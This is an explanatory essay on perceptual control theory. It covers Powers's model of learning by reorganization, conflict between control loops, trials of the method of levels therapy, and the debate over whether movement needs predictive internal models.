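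These machines show that nested loops can produce walking and balance with little computation. They are weaker evidence that animals use nested loops, since robots with quite different controllers also walk and balance. For example, Boston Dynamics, which makes some of the best-known walking robots, has said that its machines use a method that predicts the results of possible movements.

### Is everything nested control?

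Some supporters of the theory apply it to thinking as well. Psychologists use the term "cognitive control" for the processes that keep thoughts and actions in line with a goal. *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property* (2011) argues that these processes are also negative feedback loops in a hierarchy, and that control is a basic feature of all behavior. The paper is a commentary, so it does not test this view.

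The LessWrong critic who objected to the prescription model accepted control loops in tasks such as following a dot, but wanted an experiment that isolated a loop in a cognitive task. The button experiment partly does this, because keeping sizes in the right order involves more than moving a hand. However, the experimenters gave the students both the goal and the button, so the experiment showed only that people can control a sequence when asked to.

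Another critic objected that a desktop computer can run a thermostat program without being made of thermostats. Defenders of the theory replied that the person in a tracking task really is controlling the cursor, not imitating a control system. They were right, but a computer with a thermometer and a furnace would really be controlling the temperature too. The objection still holds because an observer who sees a system control one variable learns very little about how the rest of it works.

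To extend the theory to the top of the hierarchy, researchers would need to apply the test for the controlled variable to something like honesty. But nobody can calculate how far a disturbance should lower a person's sense of their own honesty. The interview version of the test has the same problem.

In 1986, Marken accepted evidence that the quick jumps of the eyes occur without feedback control, but he expected such behavior to be extremely rare. How rare it is remains an empirical question, which tracking experiments cannot settle because they use only tasks in which continuous feedback is available.

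The loops at the top of the hierarchy have no higher loop to set their reference values, so Powers looked for the source of those values in inheritance and learning.

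## Learning, and loops that conflict

In Powers's account, people inherit a set of *intrinsic variables*, such as body temperature, blood sugar and freedom from pain, each with its own reference value, but they have to learn a reference value for honesty. When an intrinsic variable strays from its reference value, the resulting *intrinsic error* causes random changes in the brain's control loops, which continue until the person's behavior happens to bring the variable back. Powers called this process *reorganization*.

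A principle such as honesty would then be whatever the top of the hierarchy contained when reorganization last stopped. If a child's lies keep ending in fights, the pain keeps changing the child's control loops, which may settle once the child either tells the truth or lies more skillfully. The inherited values determine when reorganization stops but not what it produces, so people with the same intrinsic variables can end up with very different principles.

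Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, explained that learning should start from something so crude because the process has to work from birth or even earlier, before the higher levels function. It therefore can't rely on any skill or knowledge that those levels would supply.

Powers and his colleagues took the idea in 1960 from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had built a machine called the *homeostat*. Its four units acted on one another through electric currents, and each had a needle that showed its state. Whenever a needle swung too far from the center, a switch changed that unit's connections at random and kept changing them until the needles settled.

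Random switching is practical for four units but soon becomes impractical as units are added. If each parameter has to land in the right tenth of its range, a random jump gets two parameters right once in 100 tries, and 14 parameters right once in 100 trillion. Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, admitted that for 20 years the theory had rested on the assumption that reorganization would somehow work. He compared the temptation to assume this to the old habit of settling every difficulty by appeal to God's will.

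### Runs and tumbles

The solution came from a 1980 book by the biochemist Daniel Koshland about how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium cannot steer. It swims in a straight line until some of its propelling filaments reverse, which makes it tumble and set off in a random new direction. Harvard MCB's *More Tricks in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes how the bacterium compares the chemical concentrations of the past second with those of a few seconds earlier. It tends to keep going if conditions are improving and tumbles sooner if they aren't, so its runs toward food last longer than its runs away from it, even though each direction is random.

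Powers wrote a program in which a person plays the bacterium. A dot moves across the screen, and tapping the space bar changes its direction at random. People always get it to the target, on average at least half as fast as if they could steer it.

In reorganization, the thing that moves is a set of parameters, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons:

1. Measure the intrinsic error, averaged over a much longer time than a single action takes.
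2. Change every parameter a little, each at its own rate.
3. If the error has fallen, keep the same rates and repeat.
4. If the error has risen, pick new random rates for all the parameters and repeat.
5. Make the changes smaller as the error shrinks, and stop when it is gone.

Suppose a loop has two parameters, both at 0, and works best with the first at 3 and the second at 4. Let the error be the distance from that best point, which is 5, and keep every step one unit long for simplicity. The first random direction raises only the first parameter. The error falls to 4.47, 4.12 and 4.00, then rises to 4.12, so the process tumbles. The next direction lowers the first parameter by 0.6 per step and raises the second by 0.8. After four steps the error is 1.61, and a fifth raises it to 2.00, so the process tumbles again, without ever identifying which parameter was wrong.

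With more parameters, about half of all random directions still reduce the error at first, but they reduce it by less. For the same total change in the parameters, a favorable random direction reduces the error on average 64% as much as the best direction when there are two parameters. This drops to 11% with 50 parameters, 6% with 196 and less than 0.1% with a million.

Powers reported that one model with two parameters was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps, and that the advantage grows with the number of parameters. He also used the method to solve sets of equations and found it still "respectably fast" with 50 variables. These results are encouraging for small groups of loops, but a brain that changed all its connections at once would learn extremely slowly.

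He also wrote that the method is guaranteed to reach the best solution eventually. This is true if the error has a single low point, but if it has several, the process can get stuck at a poor one, where every small change increases the error.

### An arm that learns to move

In *Arm with 14 degrees of freedom*, Powers (1994) simulated an arm with joints from the shoulder to the fingertips, but the simulation did not include learning. In a book of computer demonstrations, Powers (2008) added reorganization to an arm of this kind. Fourteen loops each have to control one joint angle, but at the start every loop's output moves all 14 joints, so a loop that corrects the elbow disturbs the other 13 joints. Reorganization adjusts the 196 weights that determine how strongly each loop moves each joint. By the end, most of the cross-connections have disappeared, and the arm can perform a Tai Chi movement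 smoothly.

The program can run in two ways. In the global version, all 196 weights tumble together when the combined error of the loops rises. In the local version, each loop changes only its own 14 weights, according to its own error. Both work, and the local version is slightly faster.

This result led Powers to propose in 2009 that reorganization happens wherever a large error persists, without a separate system to direct it. For example, if blood sugar falls and the body's stores can't restore it, the loop that regulates it may reorganize. If that fails, a higher loop registers the problem as hunger, and the animal looks for food in ways it has already learned. The food-seeking loops begin to reorganize only if these ways don't produce enough food, and they continue until the animal finds a new way to eat or starves.

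In the local version, unlike the original, a loop can also get rid of its error by changing its reference value to match whatever it perceives, like a student who responds to bad grades by deciding that grades don't matter. Powers noted in a 2013 email that reorganization, as he had modeled it, depends only on whether there is error, not on which condition the loop is trying to bring about. A loop with an inherited reference value can't get rid of its error this way, because learning can't change that value. The theory therefore still needs intrinsic variables, even if error in other loops can also start reorganization.

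In the arm simulation, Powers supplied each loop with its perception and its reference value, so the program had to learn only what to do with the error. The simulation does not show how a person comes to perceive honesty or value it. Powers had only a suggestion about how new levels form. He proposed that when the highest existing level reaches the limits of its control, pools of uncommitted neurons start to reorganize into a level above it.

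Mansell and Huddy (2020) point out in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* that he also did not compare the arm's learning with a person's. None of the tracking studies in the 2020 review modeled reorganization either.

### Reinforcement and gradients

Psychologists more often explain trial-and-error learning by *reinforcement*, in which an action that has a good result becomes more frequent. In reorganization, a bad situation causes change, and a good result only allows the change to stop.

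The two theories also disagree about what an animal learns. Powers and colleagues give the example of a rat that gets food by pressing a lever with its left paw. The next time, it may use its right paw or back into the lever. If the food strengthened the left-paw movement, it is unclear why these other movements should become more likely. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner classed all movements with the same effect as one "operant", but Powers and colleagues say this only hides the problem. In their view, the rat acquires a control loop, so its actions should be expected to vary.

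Powers also argued that reinforcement theory can't explain why food rewards a hungry animal but not a thirsty one. This argument is less convincing, because a reinforcement theorist can define reward as a fall in intrinsic error, which makes food rewarding only when the animal is short of it. The two theories then become hard to distinguish, and Powers and colleagues concede that both can account for the first phase of learning.

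They put more weight on what happens afterward. In a 1986 study, rats that had to earn all their food by pressing a lever ate 20 to 25 grams a day, whether a gram required 20 presses or 1,000. At 1,000 presses per gram, that is at least 20,000 presses a day. The rats were clearly controlling their food intake, far better than the animals whose pressing collapses at high ratios. But a rat that already knows how to press doesn't need to reorganize anything, so the study provides little evidence about how it learned.

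A more relevant test is a 1985 experiment by Marken, described by Mansell and Huddy, in which each press was as likely to move things away from the goal as toward it. Pressing in itself therefore brought no benefit, yet people pressed more often when progress toward the goal got worse. This counts against the idea that good results simply strengthen the action before them. But people may still have learned *when* to press, since a random new direction is usually better than a bad one.

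Reorganization resembles *gradient descent*, the method engineers use to train most artificial neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how the error depends on each parameter, then adjusts all of them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Reorganization requires only information about whether the error is rising or falling, so a nervous system could plausibly inherit it, but it learns more slowly when there are many parameters.

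### Two loops and one variable

The arm's loops stopped interfering with one another once each moved only its own joint. That solution is not available when two loops control the same variable and have different reference values. Suppose two people share a room that would otherwise be at 0°C, and each has a machine that can heat or cool it. One sets 18°C and the other 22°C, and both machines have a gain of 30. If o₁ and o₂ are the degrees that the machines add to the room's temperature q, then

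q = o₁ + o₂, with o₁ = 30(18 − q) and o₂ = 30(22 − q).

The solution is q = 1200/61, or about 19.7°C. The first machine's output is about −50 and the second's is about +70, so the first cools the room while the second heats it. If both people had chosen 20°C, the room would be just as warm, and each machine would add only about 10 degrees. Choosing different temperatures shifts the two outputs by 60 degrees in opposite directions, and these shifts cancel.

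If both loops have gain G, this wasted output is G(r₂ − r₁)/2 for each loop. Doubling both gains to 60 changes the outputs to about −110 and +130 but leaves the room at 19.8°C, so neither person is noticeably closer to the temperature they want.

If only the first person doubles their gain, the room cools to 19.1°C, because the temperature settles near an average of the two reference values, weighted by gain. Each person therefore benefits from having a higher gain than the other, but both lose when they both raise it. Powers and colleagues conclude that better control makes conflict more likely. At a gain of 300, a 0.4-degree disagreement wastes as much output as a 4-degree disagreement does at a gain of 30.

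The conflict gets worse if each machine's output integrates its error over time. The room then settles at exactly 20°C, where one machine has an error of −2 and the other an error of +2. Since neither error goes away, both outputs keep growing in opposite directions until one machine reaches its limit.

Limits can also destroy control. Suppose the room would be about 20°C without the machines, and neither machine can add or remove more than 15 degrees. Between 18.5 and 21.5°C, both run at full power against each other, so they do nothing to counter a draft that changes the temperature within that range.

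Mansell and Huddy describe a simulation by the psychologist Timothy Carey in which two agents conflicted over the distance between them. Agent A had to reach a fixed place while avoiding agent B, and B had to get close to A. When both had low gain, both reached their goals. When B's gain was higher, B blocked A. Raising A's gain as well made the two swing widely back and forth.

### Control that nobody chose

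As long as the machines stay within their limits, the shared room looks well regulated from outside. If someone opens a window that would otherwise cool it by 10 degrees, the temperature drops by only 0.16 degrees, half as much as with either machine alone. Someone who applied the test for the controlled variable would correctly find that the temperature is controlled, but might wrongly conclude that somebody wants it to be just under 20°C. In perceptual control theory, this apparent goal is called a *virtual reference*.

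The sociologist Kent McClelland calls such a process *collective control*. His 2004 paper on the subject is subtitled "Constructing order from conflict", and the mathematics supports this. When people act on the same variable, their gains add up, so ten people who disagree about the temperature can hold it steadier than one person acting alone. The noise level in an office or the tidiness of a shared kitchen might be stable for this reason, even though nobody is satisfied with it.

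The stability requires each participant to keep up an effort that the others cancel, and it depends on everyone having enough output. If one side tires, the variable moves toward the other side's reference value, even though no one has changed their mind. An observer who saw only the result could easily think the two sides had agreed.

### Conflict within one person

The same equations apply when both loops are in one person. *Care coordinator delivered Method of Levels therapy for people reporting first-episode psychosis* gives the example of someone who wants to socialize but also to avoid people in order to feel safe. Each goal sends the same lower loop a reference value for the amount of contact. The lower loop works well, but it keeps contact at a compromise level that is too little for one goal and too much for the other.

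Reorganizing the lower loop therefore doesn't help, because nothing it does could satisfy both goals. Strengthening one goal leads to the same stalemate as with the two machines. Powers and colleagues argue that the change has to come higher up, where the person sets the incompatible goals or decides how to pursue them. For example, the person might come to see safety as choosing whom to spend time with rather than avoiding people, so that the two goals no longer require different amounts of contact.

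Powers and colleagues think chronic conflict of this kind may be one of the main causes of psychological distress. *The Take Control Course* reports that many studies have linked goal conflict to mental health problems. In a study of people who hear voices, which Mansell and Huddy cite, distress depended on how much the voices interfered with the person's goals, even after accounting for the qualities of the voices. These findings fit the theory, but most are correlations. Distress could also make people worse at reconciling their goals, or more likely to describe them as irreconcilable.

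### The method of levels

The *method of levels* is a psychotherapy that aims to direct reorganization to the source of a conflict. Griffiths, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Care coordinator delivered method of levels therapy to improve engagement*, describe two goals for the therapist. The first is to get the person to talk freely about a problem. The second is to notice and ask about "disruptions", such as a pause, a laugh or a remark like "That might sound strange to you". A disruption may mean that a background thought has caught the person's attention. If that thought is relevant, the conversation moves to it.

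*The Take Control Course* mentions a mother who wanted her daughter to do normal things but also to keep her safe, and was reluctant to let her out of the house. In a session, such a mother might suddenly laugh while describing an argument about a party. The therapist would ask what had just occurred to her. If she said she sounded like her own mother, the therapist would ask about that next. The therapist wouldn't suggest a curfew or tell her her fears were exaggerated.

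In theory, this works because reorganization happens wherever the person's awareness is directed. Attention tends to get stuck on the symptom, so the therapist helps the person move it up to the conflicting goals and then to whatever sets them both. Random changes at that level eventually resolve the conflict.

The link between awareness and reorganization is the weakest part of this account. Powers introduced it to explain why random changes do not ruin loops that are working well. In his 2009 essay, he called awareness a "wild card" that the theory could not explain. In the local version of reorganization he proposed there, error alone directs the changes, and he acknowledged that awareness had temporarily lost its role. Yet the 2011 paper by Powers and colleagues still bases the therapy, the method of levels, on this link, which Powers's own working models of learning do not contain.

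Simulations give some support to the claim that it matters which level changes. Mansell and Huddy report a 2018 study of 20 simulated agents. In each agent, one top loop set the goals of two middle loops, which sent conflicting references to a single loop below. Agents that could reorganize regained more control than agents that could not, and they did best when only the top loop reorganized. A second study using the same software had the same result. But the programmer chose which loop would change, so the simulations don't show that a person's awareness can determine this.

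Mansell and Huddy also note that error in these agents sometimes fell early and sometimes fell suddenly, as symptoms do in therapy. In another simulation, of 5,613 cases, improvement was fastest at the start and then slowed, as it does in real patients. This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers made change more likely when error was high. Many other processes produce the same curve, such as patients losing a tenth of their remaining symptoms every week. A harder test would be to fit a model to one person and predict what that person does next. Mansell and Huddy planned to do this with people who are afraid of spiders, by measuring how close they come to a virtual spider before and after talking about their conflicting goals.

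### What the trials can establish

Trials of the method of levels have so far mainly tested whether a larger trial would be feasible. In an early one, 36 people with a first episode of psychosis received usual care, either alone or with the therapy. The trial met its recruitment target on time, and 97% of participants remained in it at the final follow-up, above the researchers' threshold of 80%.

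The 2026 trial by Griffiths and colleagues had more trouble. It trained care coordinators, the nurses, social workers and occupational therapists who see patients most often, to use the method in their routine appointments. Fourteen teams and 31 coordinators took part, more than planned, but only 49 patients did, about half the target of 96. The researchers assigned twice as many teams to the therapy as to usual care and followed patients for six months. They concluded that retaining patients would need fairly minor adjustments, but recruiting them and supervising the coordinators would need substantial changes. They wrote that a full trial would be justified only if there were plausible solutions to these problems.

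Neither trial was large enough to show reliably whether the therapy reduces distress. A larger trial, with 156 people, compared a group course based on the same theory with individual sessions of a brief form of cognitive behavioral therapy. *Experiences of a transdiagnostic group, the Take Control Course* explains that the trial was meant to test whether the course was at least not inferior to the individual sessions. This design can show that a course is good enough to offer, but not that it works by resolving conflict.

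Even a large and clear success would be weak evidence of reorganization. Many people get better without treatment. Carey and colleagues cite an estimate that 53% of people with major depression recover within 12 months. Researchers can allow for this with a control group, but that won't show them which part of the therapy helped. Someone who receives the method of levels also gets an attentive listener, a chance to talk about whatever they like and often some say over when to come. Any of these might help without reorganization in Powers's sense.

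Powers and colleagues point out that therapies based on different ideas tend to have similar effects. They take this as a sign of a common mechanism, the reorganization of conflicting goals. But if every successful therapy works by reorganization, a rival therapy's success supports the theory as much as the success of the method of levels does, and no comparison between the two could count against the theory. Powers once called the concept of reorganization "irrefutable". He was right about the logic, since changes that continue until an error disappears will stop if it does, but whether brains learn this way is an empirical question.

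Griffiths and colleagues included a questionnaire about the reorganization of goal conflict, which they call the therapy's "putative mechanism". If scores improved before symptoms did, that would be better evidence for that mechanism than recovery alone, although people who are starting to feel better may also report less conflict. Stronger evidence could come from randomly assigning people to two versions of a session. In one, the therapist would follow disruptions up to the person's higher goals. In the other, the therapist would listen just as attentively but keep the conversation on the symptom. The theory predicts that the first group would improve more, as the simulated agents did when their top loop could change.

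## Can feedback do without prediction?

Reorganization can improve a control loop, but the improved loop still responds only to an error that already exists. Most research on movement also credits the brain with *internal models*, structures that predict how the body or the world will behave, which it uses to act before an error appears. A *forward model* predicts the sensations that will follow a command. An *inverse model* supplies the command that will produce the result a person wants. Engineers call output *feedforward* when it comes from such knowledge instead of from an error. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, remark that neuroscientists often take internal models for granted.

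Explaining anticipation without prediction is probably the most serious scientific challenge for perceptual control theory. Its supporters accept that people seem to anticipate events, but argue that feedback loops can often produce the same behavior. In 2025 Mansell, Gulrez and Landman described four "prediction illusions", in which an observer mistakes control for prediction. For example, a spectator might think a fielder has worked out where the ball will land, when the fielder is only keeping the ball's image steady.

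### Delays and fast movements

In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) estimate how old sensory information is by the time it affects a muscle. Stretch reflexes can act within tens of milliseconds, but people need 100 to 150 milliseconds to correct a reach when they see the target jump. A hand moving at 50 centimeters per second travels 5 to 7.5 centimeters in that time.

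Vision can't correct a movement that ends within a tenth of a second, as most quick jumps of the eyes do. Something has to determine beforehand how far the eyes will turn. The argument for prediction is weaker for slower movements, because the loops that control muscle length are much faster than the ones that depend on sight.

Predictive theories get around the delay with an *efference copy*, a copy of the motor command that stays in the brain. When the eyes turn 10 degrees, the image shifts 10 degrees across the retina, but the world doesn't appear to move. In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain uses the copy to cancel the part of the sensation that the body's own movement caused. A forward model can use the same copy to estimate where a limb is now, without waiting for sensory feedback.

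Powers (2010), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, argued that small changes turn von Holst's diagram into an ordinary control loop. In Powers's version, the command goes only to the point where the sensory signal is subtracted from it, which for a spinal reflex is a motor neuron. The command is then a reference signal, and there is no copy of it.

This is a reasonable account of a reflex, but it doesn't show that the rest of the brain works without efference copies. Hershberger (2023) warns against confusing efference copies with reference signals. A reference signal comes before the action and specifies what the system should perceive, while an efference copy comes after the command and records what the brain has sent. Hershberger also points out that D. A. Robinson's widely accepted model of eye movements is a closed loop that contains an efference copy. Feedback and prediction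 can therefore be parts of the same mechanism.

### Reaching without sensation

Removing feedback is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. In one experiment, three rhesus monkeys learned to point at a target with a forearm they couldn't see and hold it there for about a second. Surgeons then cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arms into the spinal cord. The monkeys could now neither see nor feel the arm, but they still moved it accurately to the target, even when the experimenters had unexpectedly displaced it just before the movement began.

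The experimenters proposed that the brain sets a balance point between opposing muscles. Muscles behave somewhat like springs, and two springs pulling on a lever bring it to the same angle wherever it starts. But a spring has no sensor, so by the test for the controlled variable, these monkeys weren't controlling the position of the arm. They reached a goal by sending out a suitable command, which is an exception to the rule that behavior is the control of perception.

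The result is weaker evidence for prediction. The monkeys needed to know which muscle settings went with which target, but they could have reached it without foreseeing the arm's path or calculating any forces. A balance of springs also returns the arm to its target only if the disturbance goes away. If the arm's stiffness is 10 newtons per centimeter, a steady pull of 5 newtons will leave it half a centimeter off target, and an animal that can't sense the arm can't correct the error. The experimenters gave feedback a major role in updating and adjusting the brain's commands.

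*Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes patients with damage to the nerve cells for *proprioception*, the sense of where one's body parts are. When these patients hold out their arms and close their eyes, their arms start to wander.

### After-effects in a force field

The most influential evidence for internal models comes from people learning to move against an unfamiliar force. In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994), eight people held the handle of a robot arm and moved a cursor 10 centimeters to a target in one of eight directions. The robot could push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. In one of the two force fields, a hand moving to the right at 30 centimeters per second met a force of about 3.0 newtons backward and 3.4 newtons sideways. There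 was no force when the hand was still, so the participants could not tell before moving whether the field was on.

At first the field pushed the hand well off course, so the hand took a hooked path to the target. Over 1,000 reaches the paths became almost straight again, and many people said they no longer felt the field. On 24 randomly chosen reaches in each set of 250, the robot left the field off and hid the cursor. The hand curved the opposite way on these reaches, roughly mirroring the early mistakes. These *after-effects* grew with practice.

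A loop with fixed parameters can't explain this. The hand starts from rest with no force on it, whether or not the person has spent the past half hour in a force field, so the loop starts with the same input in both cases. The earlier reaches must have changed something inside the person. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi suggested an inverse model of the field, working alongside feedback. In their simulation, the compensating force depended on the *planned* velocity, so it could act without waiting for sensory feedback. With the field off, the simulated arm made mirror-image hooks much like the real ones.

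However, they wrote that an internal model was "by no means the only way" to recover the straight path. A person could instead learn a different reference path. If the field pushes the hand 3 centimeters to the right, a higher loop could set a path that bends 3 centimeters to the left, and the hand would go straight. Without the field, the hand would follow the bent path, which would look like an after-effect even though the brain had calculated no forces. *A critical evaluation of the force control hypothesis in motor control* (2003) examines the popular alternative, in which the brain specifies forces, and rightly separates that idea from the after-effects.

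Perceptual control theory could accommodate a learned reference path, and reorganization might be how people learn it. Its supporters would still have to show that random changes can produce such a path within a few hundred reaches. They would also have to explain why the learning carried over to a new area. Participants all practiced with the arm stretched out to the right, then moved to an area on the left where they had never felt the field. They showed after-effects there too, in a pattern that fitted the movements of the joints better than the position of the hand. They had therefore learned something more like a general rule than a list of places and forces, and this is much of what researchers mean by a model.

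Researchers later asked which signal drives such learning. In many experiments, a cursor stands for the unseen hand but moves at an angle to it, and people gradually change the direction of their reach without meaning to. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes that this change stops once the hand *feels* as if it is at the target. This would explain why the unintended part of the adaptation is about the same size for angles from 15 to 90 degrees. The proposal is also close to Powers's thinking, since the process ends when a perception reaches its goal.

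Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits less well in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*. Their participants pushed on a handle that didn't move, while the cursor moved at a fixed angle to the target whatever they did. The participants adapted even though their hands stayed in one place and they had been told to ignore the cursor. Szarka and colleagues conclude that a prediction from the motor command contributes to adaptation. But people can also feel how hard they are pushing and in which direction, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the command. There may not be a single answer, since Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that conflicting results make sense if unintended adaptation has several parts, each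 with its own goal.

### Following a target with almost no lag

When people follow an irregular target, their cursor usually trails it by 180 to 200 milliseconds, but most of this lag disappears if the target moves regularly up and down. In the 2020 study by Parker and colleagues, 28 people did both tasks with a joystick, and the lag averaged 221 milliseconds for irregular targets and 54 for regular ones.

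The simple tracking loop can't produce the shorter lag. With an integrating output, the cursor trails a steadily moving target by 1/k seconds, so a lag of 54 milliseconds needs a k of about 18.5 per second. At that value the loop is stable only if its delay is below 85 milliseconds, which is less than the fastest visual corrections take. A lag of 221 milliseconds needs a k of only 4.5, and the loop is then stable with delays up to almost 350 milliseconds.

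Parker and colleagues tested a small change to the perceptual signal. In place of the target's position T, the loop uses an extrapolated position:

p = C − (T + Kᵥ × v).

C is the cursor's position, v is the target's velocity, and Kᵥ is the weight given to that velocity. Each measurement is out of date by the loop's delay. Suppose k is 5 and the target moves at 50 pixels per second. Without the extra term, the cursor trails by 10 pixels, or 200 milliseconds. If Kᵥ is 0.2 seconds, the term adds 10 pixels to the target's measured position, and the lag disappears. Moving the cursor doesn't affect the target's velocity, so the extra term doesn't make the loop less stable, and an engineer would call it feedforward.

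They fitted both versions to each person's movements at 60 different delays and tested them on new runs. For regular targets, the original version did best with a delay of under 2 milliseconds, which is biologically impossible, and got worse as the delay grew. The extrapolating version did about equally well at every delay. It matched the timing of people's movements significantly better than the original at delays of 85 milliseconds or more, and their overall movements at 170 or more. For irregular targets, extrapolation did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and the model's cursor ran ahead of the person's.

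This is good evidence that a feedback loop can track a regular target despite a realistic delay, without storing the target's pattern. But it doesn't show that people do it this way, and Parker and colleagues didn't test a model that learns the pattern. Each version's best fit missed the person's cursor by about 24 pixels, so the case against the original is its impossible delay.

### Is extrapolation a kind of prediction?

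The signal T + Kᵥ × v is where the target will be after Kᵥ seconds if it keeps its present velocity. In that sense the loop does predict, a fifth of a second ahead. Supporters of perceptual control theory can reply, also correctly, that the signal is another perception that combines simpler ones, as the taste of lemonade does. Parr and colleagues, who put prediction at the center of their theory, use almost the same calculation. They suggest that the nervous system represents velocities, accelerations and so on, and uses them to predict a short time ahead and make up for delays.

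A more useful distinction is the one the psychologist E. C. Poulton drew in 1952 between *speed anticipation* and *course anticipation*. Speed anticipation needs only the target's present motion, while course anticipation relies on knowing the pattern and so might require an internal model. The two should differ as the target slows down to reverse direction, when someone who extrapolates from velocity will tend to run ahead but someone who knows the pattern can slow down with it. In an example from Parker and colleagues, the cursor lagged while a regular target sped up and led while the target slowed down, as expected if the person was extrapolating from velocity.

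Speed anticipation alone doesn't explain why people seem to ignore the velocity of an irregular target. Parker and colleagues suggest that people may extrapolate only when they can tell where the target will turn. If so, they need some knowledge of the pattern, at least to decide when to extrapolate. People also track a stretch of irregular movement more accurately when they have tracked it before, even if they don't notice the repetition. This must involve memory of the course, although it isn't known whether that memory reduces the lag.

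### Balancing a stick

Balancing a stick is a harder test for feedback, because errors grow before the person can correct them. Nagy and colleagues had 31 people balance a 90-centimeter stick on a cart that slid along a track. By their equations, a stick of that length that starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree will, if nobody corrects it, lean about 1.5 degrees after 230 milliseconds, a typical delay in this task. A stick a quarter as long would lean more than 3 degrees in the same time, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

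They compared two models. The first uses the angle and position from one delay ago, and how fast each was changing. The second uses an internal model to work out what the stick is doing now from that same delayed information and the forces the person has applied since. The first model matched people's balancing better, both for the 6 who had practiced for many days and for the 25 who had practiced for one day.

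The result counts against the idea that delay always forces the brain to predict, since the delay was long and the task unstable. But an earlier study of sticks balanced on a fingertip found that experts use the predictive strategy. People find it hard to judge whether a stick is leaning toward or away from them, a problem the track removes. Nagy and colleagues conclude that prediction may be necessary when a person lacks much of the relevant sensory information. They also say that both of their models need some kind of internal model, so their result doesn't clearly support Powers's simple loop.

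### Imagination

Powers allowed that people can think ahead. His 1973 book includes an *imagination mode*, which depends on his theory that a reference value is a stored memory of an earlier perception. Normally, a higher loop sends this memory to a lower loop as its goal. In imagination mode, the remembered signal goes straight back to the higher loop in place of a sensed one. The higher loop then perceives what it specified without any muscle action.

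Someone rearranging a room can use this to imagine the sofa under the window. If the imagined sofa blocks the door, a loop that controls the relationship between the furniture and the door has an error, and the person can imagine the sofa somewhere else. This kind of planning uses the same loops as action.

The imagination loop cannot predict when an action will fail. The imagined sofa always goes exactly where the person wants it, because the signal sent out comes back unchanged. A real sofa may be too heavy to move or too wide for the room. To foresee that, the person needs a forward model, which predicts how the world will respond to an attempt. One could be added to the imagination loop, but the theory would then include an internal model.

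### Three accounts of what the brain computes

Two other theories also use closed loops but rely more on prediction. *Optimal feedback control* assumes that the brain continually estimates the body's current state by combining delayed sensations with a forward model's predictions. The brain then chooses the command with the best expected result, usually judged by a combination of accuracy and low effort. *Active inference*, which Parr and colleagues defend, treats the command itself as a prediction. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the actual sensations match.

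| | Perceptual control theory | Optimal feedback control | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a goal? | A reference value | The lowest cost | A prediction of sensations |
| What does the brain work out? | How far a perception is from its reference value | The body's present state and the cheapest command | The causes of its sensations and the sensations a plan should bring |
| What sets the strength of a correction? | The gain of the loop | The costs, the noise and the time left | Confidence in the prediction |

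Optimal feedback control explains well why people correct some errors and ignore others. Suppose a cursor is at the average position of the two hands, and something pushes the left hand 2 centimeters to the right. The cursor moves 1 centimeter. To bring it back, the left hand could return 2 centimeters, or each hand could move 1 centimeter to the left. If effort is the square of the distance each hand moves, the first solution takes 4 units of effort and the second takes 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory predicts that the hands will share the correction.

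A control hierarchy can do the same if a higher loop controls the cursor and adjusts the reference positions of both hands equally. The theories differ more clearly on how the timing of a push affects the correction. The best correction for a push shortly before a movement has to end may differ from the best one for an early push, but a loop with a constant gain should begin to correct both in the same way. In perceptual control theory, a higher loop could change the gain, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Researchers can calculate this with optimal feedback control once they specify what the person is trying to minimize, but they seldom know that independently of the behavior they want to explain.

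The difference between perceptual control theory and active inference is less clear. Parr and colleagues say that their "prediction" need not concern the future, and they equate it with the set point of a loop. They regard the two theories as largely compatible, though they note that other articles in the same journal issue disagree. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, also groups the two theories together and describes keeping sensory input at its "desired (expected) level".

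Those two words usually mean different things. Someone who comes home to a cold house wants it to be 20°C but doesn't expect it to be. Active inference can call the wish a "prior belief", but only in a technical sense of "belief". The medical evidence that Parr and colleagues discuss also fits both theories. Damage to the nerve tracts from the brain to the spinal cord can make reflexes too brisk, which they interpret as too much confidence in a prediction. A control theorist would say that the loop gain is too high.

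The theories do differ about perception. In active inference, what a person perceives is a compromise between sensation and prior belief. In Powers's loop, the perceptual signal comes from the senses and the reference value doesn't alter it. An experimenter could test this by secretly blocking a person's arm, asking them to move it, and then asking where they feel it is. If they feel it closer to the intended position than it really is, Powers's basic loop would need to change. The result would also favor active inference, but less strongly, because an efference copy could cause a similar shift.

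### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some theorists have tried to settle the question with a proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, whose homeostat had inspired the idea of reorganization, published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is much weaker than the title, which suggests that every controller needs an internal model.

Suppose drafts cool a room by 0, 1 or 2 degrees, and a heater can add 0, 1 or 2. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, which they measure by the outcome's *entropy*, or unpredictability. A heater that responds to a 1-degree draft sometimes with 1 degree of heat and sometimes with 2 would give more uniform results if it always used the amount that produces the more common outcome. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each draft. If two amounts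 of heat had the same outcome, the simplest regulator would use only one of them. So the simplest of the best regulators uses one heater setting for each draft, and this correspondence is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

A correspondence of this kind need not involve prediction. Powers's loop has one too, since its output mirrors a steady disturbance that it never senses. The criterion of success is also odd, because a heater that always leaves the room exactly 5 degrees too cold would meet it by having perfectly uniform outcomes. In the proof, the regulator can respond directly to the state of the system, while a feedback loop may receive only the error.

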